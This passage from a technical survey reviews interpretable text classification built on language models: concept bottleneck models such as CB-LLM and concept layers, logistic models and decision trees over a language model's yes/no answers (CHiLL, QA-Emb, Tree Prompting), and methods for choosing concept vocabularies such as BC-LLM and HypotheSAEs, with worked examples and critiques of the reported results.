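This also explains why accuracy rises almost to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Without correction, RoBERTa learns only to imitate the embedding model, and the class labels affect only the choice of concepts and the final readout. Correction lets the labels shape the whole network, as they do in fine-tuning. On SST2, it closes 0.0395 of the 0.0450 accuracy gap. The test remains fair because the model never sees a test text's class and has to infer it. But correction changes what the scores mean, so adjusting one by hand has the same problem as adjusting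 a price score that really tracks anger.

Sun and colleagues present the step as a fix for the embedding model's mistakes, since its scores may not match human reasoning. They don't discuss the other explanation for the higher accuracy. One could test it by shuffling each text's corrected scores among the concepts of its class, so that the concept names become meaningless but the scores still indicate the class. If accuracy stayed the same, better concept scores could not explain the gain.

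The correction preserves differences between concepts within a class, so the concepts don't just duplicate the class label. The five Yelp reviews that most strongly activate "Good breakfast options" are all about breakfast. One of the top five for "Clever and unexpected humor" in SST2 reads like a complaint about slapstick, which suggests that the network responds to the subject of humour as well as to the reviewer's opinion.

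### Human ratings and the "overpriced" concept

Sun and colleagues also asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge the corrected model. In one task, workers saw a concept's name with the texts that activated it most and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the name fit the texts. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, against 2.75 for the baseline with labels from Llama3-8B. The two tied at 3.47 on SST2, so the difference comes from the other three datasets. In a second task, workers compared the concepts that contributed most to each model's prediction. They clearly favoured CB-LLM in 27.7% of all judgments and slightly favoured it in another 22.3%.

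These ratings are good evidence that a concept's strongest examples fit its name. They can't reveal the problem with the correction, because a negative review that praises the food would score low on "delicious food" and never appear among the top examples. The study also left out the uncorrected model, so it can't show whether the correction made the concepts more or less recognisable. The second task measures only which explanation people find more convincing, although Sun and colleagues call both tasks tests of faithfulness.

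A more direct test is to remove a concept and see which predictions change. Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model because what counts as expensive varies between people and places. One review praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. Its prediction changed from negative to positive, and "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" now contributed most. Predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed in this way, and a separate language model classified 2,162 of those reviews (79%) as strongly implying "overpriced". Removing "Unappetizing food" changed the predictions for 370 reviews, of which 313 (85%) matched that concept.

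This shows that "overpriced" affects predictions and mostly concerns price. The result would be easier to interpret with a base rate, since many negative reviews whose predictions did not change may also complain about price. Predictions for the other 564 reviews changed although the second model found no strong complaint about price in them. That model may have missed some complaints, but the correction could also explain this. During training, "overpriced" could have a nonzero score only in negative reviews, so its activation probably reflects general dissatisfaction too.

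Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, go further and predict from the similarity between texts and concepts alone. They drop the trained concept network because their method is for tasks with only a few labelled examples.

### Concept layers inside the network

CB-LLM puts its concepts just before the readout. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, instead insert them into the middle of a trained network. They cut the network into an earlier part g and a later part h, pass each concept's name or description through g, and scale the result to length one. Let M be the matrix that has these concept vectors as its rows. Multiplying M by a text's hidden state g(x) gives its similarity to each concept, scaled by the length of g(x). The pseudo-inverse M⁺ then turns the list of similarities back into a hidden state,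 so the new model computes

h′(M⁺M g(x))

where h′ is a retrained version of h. In a step they call welding, Bidusa and Markovitch train h′ to reproduce the original network's hidden states. They freeze g, because changing it would change what the similarities mean. A second concept layer can go in later in the network by the same method.

The experiments used a small sentence-embedding model with six layers and hidden states of 384 numbers, along with 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category graph. On Yelp, accuracy was 90.8% with one concept layer chosen for the task and 91.1% with two, compared with 90.8% for the original model. Across three datasets, the new models agreed with the original on 93% to 99% of texts.

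The Yelp concepts include "Food and drink", "Nightlife", "Economy" and "Potato museums", and hardly any of the names express an opinion. Someone who knew only how closely a review related to these topics could not tell whether it was favourable. The model classifies about 91% of reviews correctly, so its scores must carry information about sentiment that the names don't cover. M⁺M projects the hidden state onto the space that the concept vectors span, and any other set of vectors spanning the same space would produce the same output. The result shows that about 100 dimensions are enough for the task, but not that these 100 names describe what the model uses. The step from scores to output is also hard to follow, because it passes through another Transformer layer and a small neural network.

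Bidusa and Markovitch demonstrate an intervention similar to the "overpriced" one. Reducing the "Economy" score changed the predictions for some Yelp reviews from negative to positive, including a review that complained about the price of a margarita and a shrimp cocktail. They give only examples, so it is unclear how many unrelated predictions changed. They compare their method with CB-LLM but did not run it. They note that CB-LLM needs an outside language model to generate concepts, serves one task at a time and has concepts only in its last layer. They did not conduct a human study.

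Ranjbar and colleagues did run CB-LLM. Their Gated Concept Adapters read from several layers but leave the hidden states passing between layers unchanged, so only the final prediction has to go through concepts. At each chosen layer, a small network turns a token's hidden state into raw scores r, and a gate then shrinks some of them:

c = σ((W r + b)/τ) ⊙ r

Here σ squeezes each gate value to between 0 and 1, τ controls how sharply the gates switch, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The model takes a weighted average over tokens to get one list of scores for each layer. Concept j at layer ℓ adds aₖℓ wₖⱼ cⱼ to the logit for class k, where wₖⱼ is a fixed weight and aₖℓ is layer ℓ's share of the attention for class k. This share depends on the text, so a concept's overall weight varies from text to text. Extra terms in the training loss encourage the model to use few concepts and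 to avoid overlap between them.

On AG News, the adapters scored 94.4% when trained jointly with the encoder and 95.1% when trained on a frozen encoder already fine-tuned for the task. CB-LLM scored 94.5% in a single run, and ordinary RoBERTa scored 94.8%. Performance dropped more on harder tasks. On GoEmotions, which has 28 overlapping emotion labels, the average F1 score across labels fell from 0.523 for RoBERTa to 0.459 with joint training and 0.509 with the frozen encoder.

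The models' concepts differed more than their accuracies did. Concept-label purity, which measures how closely concepts line up with single classes, was 0.82 for CB-LLM and 0.51 and 0.39 for the two adapter models. A high value is expected for CB-LLM because its correction ties every concept to one class. The adapter models' concepts overlapped less, with average correlations of 0.20 and 0.18, compared with 0.28 for CB-LLM. In the adapter models, deleting the concepts that most supported a prediction lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.40 and 0.43 more than random deletion did, compared with 0.31 more in CB-LLM.

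That last difference isn't evidence that the adapters' concepts are easier to understand. On GoEmotions, the largest deletion effect came from a control model with a single bottleneck and no training terms to encourage distinct concepts. Two language models propose names for the concepts from typical phrases and examples, and a third chooses between the proposals.

Concept scores can help control a classifier's behavior even when the concepts' names are unreliable. In a toxicity classifier, Ranjbar and colleagues trained a small set of multipliers on the concept scores to make predictions less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Before this training, swapping one identity term for another changed the toxicity logit by 0.45 on average. Afterwards, it changed the logit by 0.24, and the F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698. The procedure did not use the concepts' names, and nobody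 chose which concepts to suppress.

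## Linear models and decision trees built on questions a language model answers

In a Text Bottleneck Model, the language model only answers fixed questions about a text, and an ordinary statistical model uses the answers to make a prediction. Other systems with this design take their questions from experts or use a decision tree to make the prediction.

Suppose there are d yes/no questions, and let aⱼ(x) be 1 if the language model answers "yes" to question j about text x, and 0 if it answers "no". A logistic model sets

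log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁a₁(x) + … + w_d a_d(x)

where p is the probability of the outcome and the left side is its log-odds, or logit. Changing answer j from no to yes while all the others stay the same adds wⱼ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^wⱼ. For a continuous outcome, a linear regression takes the place of the logistic one. As in CB-LLM, training usually penalises large weights. The penalty on absolute sizes is called a lasso. A ridge penalty, on the squares, shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and an elastic net combines the two.

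A decision tree starts with a yes-or-no question about the text. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. At each node, CART, the standard algorithm for building trees, picks the question that best separates the classes. It usually measures separation by Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in a group. A group containing a single class has an impurity of 0.

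### One wrong answer in two models

Suppose the task is again to predict whether a reviewer recommends a restaurant, and the review is "Superb noodles, but bring earplugs. No complaints about the staff or the bill." An illustrative logistic model has an intercept b of 0.4 and four yes-or-no questions. "Does the reviewer praise the food?" has a weight of +1.6. The other three questions are whether the reviewer complains about the service (−1.3), the price (−0.9) and noise (−0.5). The correct answers are yes, no, no and yes, so the log-odds are 0.4 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of a recommendation is 0.82.

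A small tree built from the same questions might look like this. The number at each leaf is the share of training reviews there that recommend the restaurant.

1. Complains about the service? If no, go to 2. If yes, go to 4.
2. Praises the food? If yes, 0.90. If no, go to 3.
3. Complains about the price? If yes, 0.25. If no, 0.55.
4. Praises the food? If no, 0.05. If yes, go to 5.
5. Complains about noise? If yes, 0.20. If no, 0.50.

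The review reaches a leaf after two questions, where the predicted probability of a recommendation is 0.90. If the words "complaints about the staff" lead the language model to answer "yes" to the service question, the logistic model subtracts 1.3 and still narrowly predicts a recommendation. The tree sends the review to questions 4 and 5, and the predicted probability falls to 0.20.

| Wrong answer | Logistic model | Tree |
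|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Complains about the service: yes | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Praises the food: no | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Complains about the price: yes | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Complains about noise: no | 0.88 | 0.90 |

In the logistic model, a wrong answer always shifts the log-odds by that question's weight. In the tree, it has no effect if the question isn't on the review's path, but an error at the first question sends the review to leaves fitted to quite different reviews. Errors are more likely on longer paths. If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of seven correct answers in a row is 48%. The tree's accuracy falls by less than this because several leaves can predict the same class, and a tree trained on the language model's answers partly adjusts to its usual errors.

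The logistic model can also use probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If the service complaint had a probability of 0.6, the model would subtract 0.78 and predict 0.67, whereas the tree would have to follow a single branch.

### Clinicians' questions about patient notes

*CHiLL* (McInerney et al., 2023) built logistic models on a language model's answers to questions about hospital records. It used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, partly because hospitals are reluctant to send patient data to an outside company. Three of its tasks used the public MIMIC-III records to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, and a range of diagnosis groups. Ten questions asked whether the patient had each of the ten most common diagnosis codes. Two broader questions asked whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening.

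The fourth task was to label chest X-ray reports with 12 findings. A radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions for it, such as "Does this patient have bulging fissures?"

The model's inputs were the answers, coded either as binary values (1 or 0) or as probabilities, P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)). The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

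| Model | Diagnosis groups | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT, fine-tuned | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Logistic, frequencies of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Logistic, frequencies of 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| Logistic, yes/no answers | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Logistic, answer probabilities | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
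| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

With probabilities, the questions outperformed direct prompting on readmission and X-ray reports and roughly tied with it on the other two tasks. But the logistic model was trained on labelled cases and the direct prompt included none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. More than half of the advantage on X-ray reports comes from a single label, "no finding", for which Flan-T5's direct answers usually ranked reports with the label below reports without it (an AUROC of 0.230).

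Some of the probabilities may reflect more than the answers to their questions. In predicting deaths in hospital, a model scored 0.697 when given patients' true codes for ten diagnoses, 0.699 when given yes/no answers about the same codes, and 0.752 when given probabilities. McInerney and colleagues credit such gains to the information about uncertainty in the probabilities. The gains could also come from leakage, since the probability that a patient has heart failure, for example, may partly reflect how ill the patient sounds. This evidence is only suggestive because the confidence intervals overlap and the codes are themselves noisy.

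Adding the two broader questions raised the score for deaths from 0.752 to 0.806, but asking whether a condition is life-threatening is close to asking about the outcome itself. McInerney and colleagues warn against questions that paraphrase the outcome, such as whether the patient is at risk of death. Some of the X-ray questions have the same weakness. One asks whether the patient has an enlarged heart, which is the definition of cardiomegaly, one of the 12 findings.

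The radiologist also marked which questions should matter for each finding. Ranking the questions by coefficient matched these judgments with an average AUROC of 0.67, better than chance but far from close agreement. Reading the coefficients was useful in at least one case, where the model's prediction of edema contradicted the label. The radiologist checked the answers behind the prediction, then the report, and concluded that the label was wrong.

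### Questions that predict brain activity

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study which properties of language different parts of the brain respond to. Its method, QA-Emb, treats the list of answers as an embedding in which each coordinate corresponds to a question. The data were fMRI scans of three people listening to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. The scans measure activity in about 100,000 small regions, or voxels.

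GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" For each word in a story, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B answered the questions about the preceding ten words. A ridge regression then predicted the scans from their averaged answers. On two stories not used in training, predicted and measured activity had an average correlation of 0.116. This was 5% higher than with features from BERT and 7% lower than with the best features from LLaMA models.

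The other main baseline was Eng1000, an established interpretable method with 985 features based on which words tend to occur together. Benara and colleagues reported a 26% improvement over it, but the averages in their table (0.114 against 0.097) give about 18%. They then used an elastic net to cut their list to 29 questions, which gave a correlation of 0.122 for one listener, against 0.118 for the full Eng1000.

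Because each feature has a name, researchers can map its coefficients onto the cortex. The question about physical settings had large coefficients in regions that earlier studies had linked to places, and the maps for the two best-predicted listeners were similar. This is good evidence that the answers track something close to what the question is about.

Answering hundreds of questions about every word is slow, so Benara and colleagues trained one RoBERTa network to give all 674 answers at once. Its answers matched the original yes/no answers 88.5% of the time. The average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, or to 0.113 when the network gave probabilities instead of yes/no answers. The drop was small because each prediction draws on many questions and many overlapping passages. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that any particular answer is correct.

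### Trees made of prompts

*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) builds a decision tree in which every node is a prompt. In the main version, each prompt consists of labelled examples drawn at random from the training data, followed by the text to classify. The language model's output determines the branch through a simple rule, such as whether "Positive" or "Negative" is more probable. CART chooses among the candidate prompts as it would among ordinary features. The tree can therefore use many more training examples than would fit in one prompt, while classifying a text requires model calls only for the nodes on its path.

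| Average over 13 classification datasets | GPT-J accuracy | Calls per text | LLaMA-2 7B accuracy | Calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with examples | 69.7% | 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| Best prompts combined | 80.4% | 40 | 81.4% | 40 |
| One tree | 82.9% | 8.9 | 84.8% | 6.6 |
| Ensemble of trees | 84.0% | 32.3 | 85.9% | 35.4 |

Trees did less well against fine-tuning. A single tree using GPT-2 Large was more accurate than a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on three of the eleven datasets with fine-tuning results, and an ensemble of trees was more accurate on five. On tweets labelled with six emotions, fine-tuning reached 81.9% accuracy and the single tree reached 46.4%.

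A node made of random examples has no name, so these trees are hard to read. Morris and colleagues also tried written instructions, which were both easier to read and more accurate. With GPT-2 Small and about five calls per text, the instructions raised a tree's average accuracy on four datasets from 73.4% to 86.6%.

But the instructions can simply restate the task. In the tree for emotions, the question at the first node is whether the tweet expresses love, and at a later node whether it expresses anger. Love and anger are both classes the tree is meant to predict. A tweet's path through the tree therefore shows the order in which the prompts tested the classes, but not what in the tweet expressed love. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) try to make the nodes more informative by repeatedly rewriting each question in response to the texts it misclassifies. Their tuberculosis example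 breaks the diagnosis into questions about symptoms, and they report accuracy at least as good as that of other prompting methods.

### Using the language model only during training

QA-Emb, CHiLL and Tree Prompting all need a neural network to process each new text. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, remove it once training is over, leaving a linear model or a tree over words and phrases. They call the results Aug-imodels. The linear version computes

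log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σᵢ w·φ(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the i-th phrase in the text, φ(sᵢ) is its embedding and w is a learned vector of weights. The product w·φ(s) is a single number for each phrase, so the trained model is just a dictionary of phrases and coefficients. Classifying a text means looking up its phrases and adding their coefficients.

Similar phrases have similar embeddings, so the method can also give sensible coefficients to phrases that were not in the training data. A model trained on phrases of one or two words produced coefficients for three-word phrases, and these had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's sentiment ratings, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary linear model trained on three-word phrases.

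The tree version starts each split with the phrase that CART would choose. GPT-3 suggests similar phrases, and the algorithm keeps those that don't make the split worse. For example, a node that began with "dull" later included "dreary" and "lifeless" too.

On four datasets of financial news, film reviews and tweets, the linear version was 0.3 to 7.8 percentage points more accurate than the better of two standard models based on phrase counts, and 4 to 6 points less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT. The trees did worse than the linear models. But the linear model is about a thousand times smaller than BERT, needs no graphics card and predicts almost instantly. Singh and colleagues also used it for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest, which lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

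These phrase features are easier to check than a language model's answers, but they lose much of the meaning that an answer can capture. Anyone can check whether a review contains "a steal", but the phrase has the same coefficient whether the reviewer means that the price was low or that it was too high. A reader who wants to know how price affects the predictions must also find every phrase about price, and one of the film-review datasets has 108,800 different three-word phrases.

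### Reading coefficients when questions overlap

A coefficient measures how the prediction changes when one answer changes and the others stay the same. If two questions overlap, few real texts differ in the answer to only one of them. The 29 questions in the short version of QA-Emb include "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and the same question with "reference" instead of "mention". Benara and colleagues rank the questions by the average size of their coefficients, with the top question set to 1. The two location questions come last, at 0.547 and 0.545, so location looks like the least important property on the list.

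That conclusion doesn't follow, because if two questions always get the same answer, the data determine only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. A ridge penalty is then smallest when the weights are equal, so each question shows half of the joint effect. If the two location coefficients usually have the same sign, their combined size would average about 1.09, and location would rank first. A lasso penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it may arbitrarily keep one question and drop the other.

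Overlap between features can also produce coefficients with misleading signs. *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models* (Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues, 2025) predicted severe bleeding after birth from details in pregnancy notes and other records. In its logistic model, "preexisting diabetes" has an odds ratio (e^w) of 1.17, and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" has an odds ratio of 0.84. A woman who had type 2 diabetes before her pregnancy should count as "yes" for both features, so the two effects largely cancel. The 0.84 is better read as a comparison with women who had some other form of preexisting diabetes than as a sign that type 2 diabetes protects against bleeding.

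A coefficient can have a surprising sign for reasons other than overlap. In the X-ray model of McInerney and colleagues, a dark area at the top of the lung has a negative coefficient for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Such an area can indicate air around the lung, which can itself cause atelectasis, so one would expect a positive coefficient. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find the air, which can be an emergency, often don't mention the collapse. If so, the coefficient accurately reflects how radiologists write reports but would mislead anyone who used it to learn about lungs.

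Noisy answers make coefficients even harder to interpret, because each coefficient is fitted to the language model's answers rather than to the property the question is about. Random errors usually pull a coefficient towards zero, and the coefficient of an overlapping question with more reliable answers can pick up part of the effect.

### Comparisons with direct prediction

The clearest recent comparison in medicine is by Woo and colleagues, who trained models to predict bleeding on data from 15,399 births and tested them on 4,593 later ones. In one approach, a language model extracted features from the notes, and logistic regression or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, made predictions from those features and structured records such as laboratory results. These models had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for models that used only the structured records. Llama-3.1-8B,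 fine-tuned to predict bleeding directly from the notes, scored 0.79 to 0.80.

The extracted features therefore captured most of the useful information in the notes, though the direct model did slightly better without the structured records. The direct model was fine-tuned, which makes it a stronger baseline than a prompted model would be. However, one of the extracted features was whether the notes described the woman as at high risk of postpartum hemorrhage, which is a clinician's prediction of the outcome.

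Evidence on prompting without fine-tuning is mixed. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested six language models with five prompting strategies on seven tasks from MIMIC-III, and the models did not beat conventional machine learning on any outcome with any strategy. That suggests prompting is a weak baseline for such tasks, but it doesn't show that asking a list of questions would do better. *ClinicRealm* is more favourable to direct prediction, reporting that modern language models perform robustly on clinical notes.

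Direct risk scores can also be unstable. In 44,000 simulations, *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that clinically irrelevant details shifted language models' estimates of hospitalization risk in nearly all settings. Basing the prediction on answers to fixed questions should limit this problem, because an irrelevant detail can then change the prediction only by changing an answer. The study did not test a model built this way, though, and the answers might be unstable too.

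*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for suspected appendicitis in children that follows this reasoning. A language model extracts clinical values from a doctor's description, a separate check marks implausible values as missing, and XGBoost computes the risk. A doctor can inspect and correct the inputs, but XGBoost combines too many trees for a person to follow the calculation.

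Broad questions can work as well as specific ones. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) first used GPT-4o-mini to answer questions about each organ system from hospital discharge notes. Three questions, about the patient's health, risk of death and risk of readmission, led to equally good predictions. The shorter list is cheaper, but two of its questions require the language model to make a forecast.

Social scientists often care more about the coefficient than the prediction, so asking a language model to predict the outcome can't replace a regression. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reran regressions from several studies with labels from different language models and compared the results with those from human labels. In one study, a coefficient changed sign. In another, the best generative model came close to the human benchmark, while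 others overstated the effect. Some of these regressions may use the labels as the outcome, whereas question-based models use the answers as predictors. Even so, the results are a good reason to repeat an analysis with a second language model before drawing conclusions from its coefficients.

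## Finding and choosing the concept vocabulary

A radiologist wrote CHiLL's 105 questions about X-ray reports, and GPT-4 wrote QA-Emb's 674 questions about stories, but neither list could cover everything worth asking. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives smoking as an example. The questions for a model of hospital readmission could include whether a patient smokes, has quit or uses any addictive substance, and each of these can be refined further.

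The problem can be stated as an optimisation. Let S be a set of K concepts, and let θ be the weights of a readout that uses the annotator's scores for them. Feng and colleagues define the value of S as

L(S) = max_θ E[log p(Y | X, θ, S)]

which is the average log-probability that the best possible readout gives to the correct label. The aim is to find a small S with a high L(S). Nobody can enumerate the candidates, and testing a new one requires the annotator to score it on every training text.

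### Completeness, redundancy and size

A vocabulary is complete if nothing else in the text would improve the prediction. The best possible prediction is usually unknown, so a common measure uses an opaque model as the reference:

completeness = (A_S − A_chance) / (A_reference − A_chance)

Here A stands for accuracy. If the concepts give 80%, the opaque model 90% and guessing 50%, completeness is 0.75.

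A completeness score depends on more than the concepts. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which works with data about linked objects, measures completeness relative to an opaque baseline, and its scores reach 112% because some concept models beat that baseline. On one task, completeness is 27% with a linear readout and 100% with a deeper one. Leakage can also inflate the score. In a synthetic test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the available information allowed an accuracy of at most about 83%, but a bottleneck scored much higher.

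A concept c is redundant given S if adding it to S hardly changes L(S), so redundancy depends on what else is in the set. Two near-duplicates are each redundant given the other, but removing both could lose important information. The size of the set is K. Feng and colleagues design their method for at most about 20 concepts, whereas Guide Labs' Atlas library for text generation has 33,000.

With unlimited data, adding a concept can never lower L(S), so completeness favours long lists. Long lists take more effort to read, and overlapping questions split the weights between them. Removing the overlap can also reduce accuracy, because asking the same thing in two ways averages out some of the annotator's mistakes. A single concept that restates the answer does well on all three criteria, so a separate rule is needed to exclude such synonyms.

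### One selection step with numbers

Suppose a model has one concept, "praises the food", and room for one more. Its training data are 100 invented reviews, 52 of which recommend the restaurant.

| Praises the food | Complains about the service | Recommend | Don't recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| No | No | 6 | 12 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 16 |

The other candidate, "calls a dish delicious", is true of 62 of the 65 reviews that praise the food and of no other review. Forty-three of those 62 reviews recommend the restaurant.

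| Concepts in a logistic model | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | 73% | −57.6 |
| Calls a dish delicious | 72% | −59.0 |
| Complains about the service | 72% | −58.2 |
| Praises the food + calls a dish delicious | 73% | −57.6 |
| Praises the food + complains about the service | 78% | −49.8 |

The two candidates are equally accurate on their own, so a method that ranks candidates one at a time would rank them equally. Once the model includes a concept for whether a review praises the food, "delicious" adds almost nothing, while the service question changes the prediction for the 15 reviews that praise the food but not the service. Ten of those predictions become correct and five become wrong.

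### Asking a language model for a list

The easiest way to get candidate concepts is the one used in CB-LLM, where Sun and colleagues ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. This takes only a few calls and no training texts. But the list reflects what ChatGPT already associates with each class, which may not be what separates the classes in a particular dataset. For example, a concept that is typical of every class doesn't help tell them apart. The method also can't find patterns in the dataset that ChatGPT doesn't already associate with a class.

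Feng and colleagues compared such a list with concepts drawn from data. They tested both on telling apart bird species within the same family, using photographs from the dataset described earlier. A bottleneck built from 370 concepts that a language model suggested for birds reached 55.5% accuracy. When a language model instead proposed concepts after seeing which short descriptions of the training images best predicted the label, accuracy was 64.0%, even though the prompt didn't mention that the labels were species. The confidence intervals overlap and the task used images, but there is similar evidence from text.

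That evidence comes from Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*. They built a dataset of 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a location and a language, and tested how well different methods could recover those attributes. Prompting a language model with sample articles gave an average F1 score of 0.51, while their own method, described below, reached 0.73.

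### Bayesian search with a language model

BC-LLM, Feng and colleagues' method, repeatedly revises a set of K concepts. It tries to sample from the posterior, the probability of each set given the data. A standard way to do this is to replace one concept at a time. In each replacement, called a Metropolis step, the algorithm draws a candidate from a proposal distribution Q and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the old and new sets explain the labels.

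A language model can supply the proposals, but what it should see first is a delicate choice. If it sees no data, most proposals are irrelevant and the algorithm wastes annotator calls on rejecting them. If it sees all the data, and one treats its proposals as draws from the posterior, the acceptance probability becomes 1 and nothing can correct a bad idea. BC-LLM therefore splits the texts at random in each step. The language model proposes concepts using one half, S₁, and the other half, S₂, decides whether to accept them:

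α = min{1, p(y₂ | y₁, new set, X) / p(y₂ | y₁, old set, X)}

Here y₁ and y₂ are the labels in the two halves. If the new set makes the held-out labels more probable, the algorithm always accepts it. If the new set makes them a fifth as probable, the algorithm accepts it one time in five, which helps the search leave a mediocre set that no single replacement would improve.

In the restaurant example, suppose the old set pairs food with "calls a dish delicious", and the candidate is the service question. If the 100 reviews were the held-out half and the weights were fixed at their fitted values, the labels would be about 2,400 (e^7.8) times as probable under the new set as under the old one. The algorithm would accept the service question at once and reverse the change only about once in 2,400 attempts.

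In practice, each update works as follows.

1. Before the search, a language model extracts short keyphrases from every text, such as "diabetes" or "lives alone".
2. The algorithm drops one concept and fits a model to the remaining concepts and the keyphrases, to find which keyphrases would add most.
3. The language model turns the top keyphrases into about ten yes/no questions and gives each a probability. The prompt forbids vague questions and any that would agree with an existing one more than 95% of the time.
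4. The language model answers all ten questions for each text in a single call.
5. The algorithm picks one candidate, favouring those that fit better, and applies a version of the Metropolis step adapted to batches.

The experiments make five passes through the K concepts, starting with a greedy pass that picks the best candidate each time. With K = 5, that is about 25 calls per text after the keyphrase step. Feng and colleagues contrast this with the hundreds or thousands of concepts that other methods score in advance. Part of the reduction comes from batching, since 25 calls with ten questions each produce 250 answers. With the same batching, the list of 370 bird concepts would take 37 calls per image.

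Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of texts grows, the long-run distribution of the search concentrates on the best concept set, even if the language model's proposals are not consistent with any prior. The proof assumes that the best set is unique, apart from the order of its concepts, and beats every other set by a fixed margin. It also assumes that, whatever the other concepts are, the language model proposes a suitable missing concept with at least a fixed probability η. The result therefore allows for "poor" proposals, but it does not apply if the language model would never propose a concept that the best set needs.

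The guarantee also concerns the long run, so it doesn't cover a run of only five passes. The proof's lower bound on the probability of reaching the best set within one pass is η^K, which is one in 100,000 if η is 0.1 and K is 5. That is a worst case, and the greedy start should help a great deal. The best set is also defined by the annotator's answers, so it can include a concept that the annotator scores inaccurately.

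On the birds, BC-LLM reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for a bottleneck using human-labelled concepts and 66.4% for an image network with a retrained last layer. Feng and colleagues also tested an error-driven loop like that of Text Bottleneck Models, which adds concepts based on a few mistakes and never revises those concepts. The loop scored 53.8% with GPT-4o-mini. With Claude 3.5 Haiku it scored 64.0%, compared with 66.5% for BC-LLM. The loop's disadvantage therefore depends largely on which language model runs it.

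Results were more modest on real hospital notes. An existing model predicted readmission of heart-failure patients from laboratory values and similar records, with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding four BC-LLM concepts raised this to 0.64, while adding concepts from either of the other two methods gave 0.59, but there were only 500 test patients and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Four clinicians, who did not know which method had produced which feature, gave BC-LLM's concepts an average relevance of 2.5 out of 3, and no other method scored above 2.1. Some concepts pointed to actions the hospital could take, such as scheduling follow-up appointments.

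BC-LLM averages the predictions of up to 20 models in these experiments, so its output is harder to follow than a single sum of weighted scores. But it also shows how often each concept appears across the models, whereas a single list of concepts would leave out the alternatives. For example, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sampled readmission models and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%.

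### Starting from a direction in the data

One can also find a useful numerical pattern first and then look for words that describe it, instead of asking for words and then testing them. Zhong and colleagues do this for yes/no descriptions such as "discusses the U.S. election". Gradient descent can't adjust a sentence, so they temporarily replace each description with a unit vector v. They use the dot product v·e(x) in place of the yes/no answer, where e(x) is the embedding of text x.

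Gradient descent finds the direction v that best fits the data. The system then sorts sample texts by their dot product with v and asks a language model what distinguishes those at the top. It tests the suggested descriptions on the texts, keeps the five whose results correlate best with the dot product, and chooses the one that fits the data best. In each of ten rounds, it drops the least useful description and searches for a replacement.

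Both parts of the method help. On the news dataset with planted attributes, the F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when the system chose five suggestions at random instead of using the direction, and to 0.58 without the ten rounds of replacement. The method also works for grouping texts and tracking changes over time. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is slow, because it needs many annotator calls, and that its descriptions sometimes overlap. For example, when they asked which user queries Llama-3-70B answered worse than Claude 3 Opus, two of the three descriptions were "presents a technical question" and "contains code snippets".

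*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, which first trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings without using the target. This network turns each embedding into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the embedding from the few that are not zero. Because each text activates so few features, many of them correspond to something a person can recognise. A lasso then selects, say, 20 features that predict the target. For each one, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly and proposes several names. The system keeps the name that best separates strongly from weakly activating texts among 200 others.

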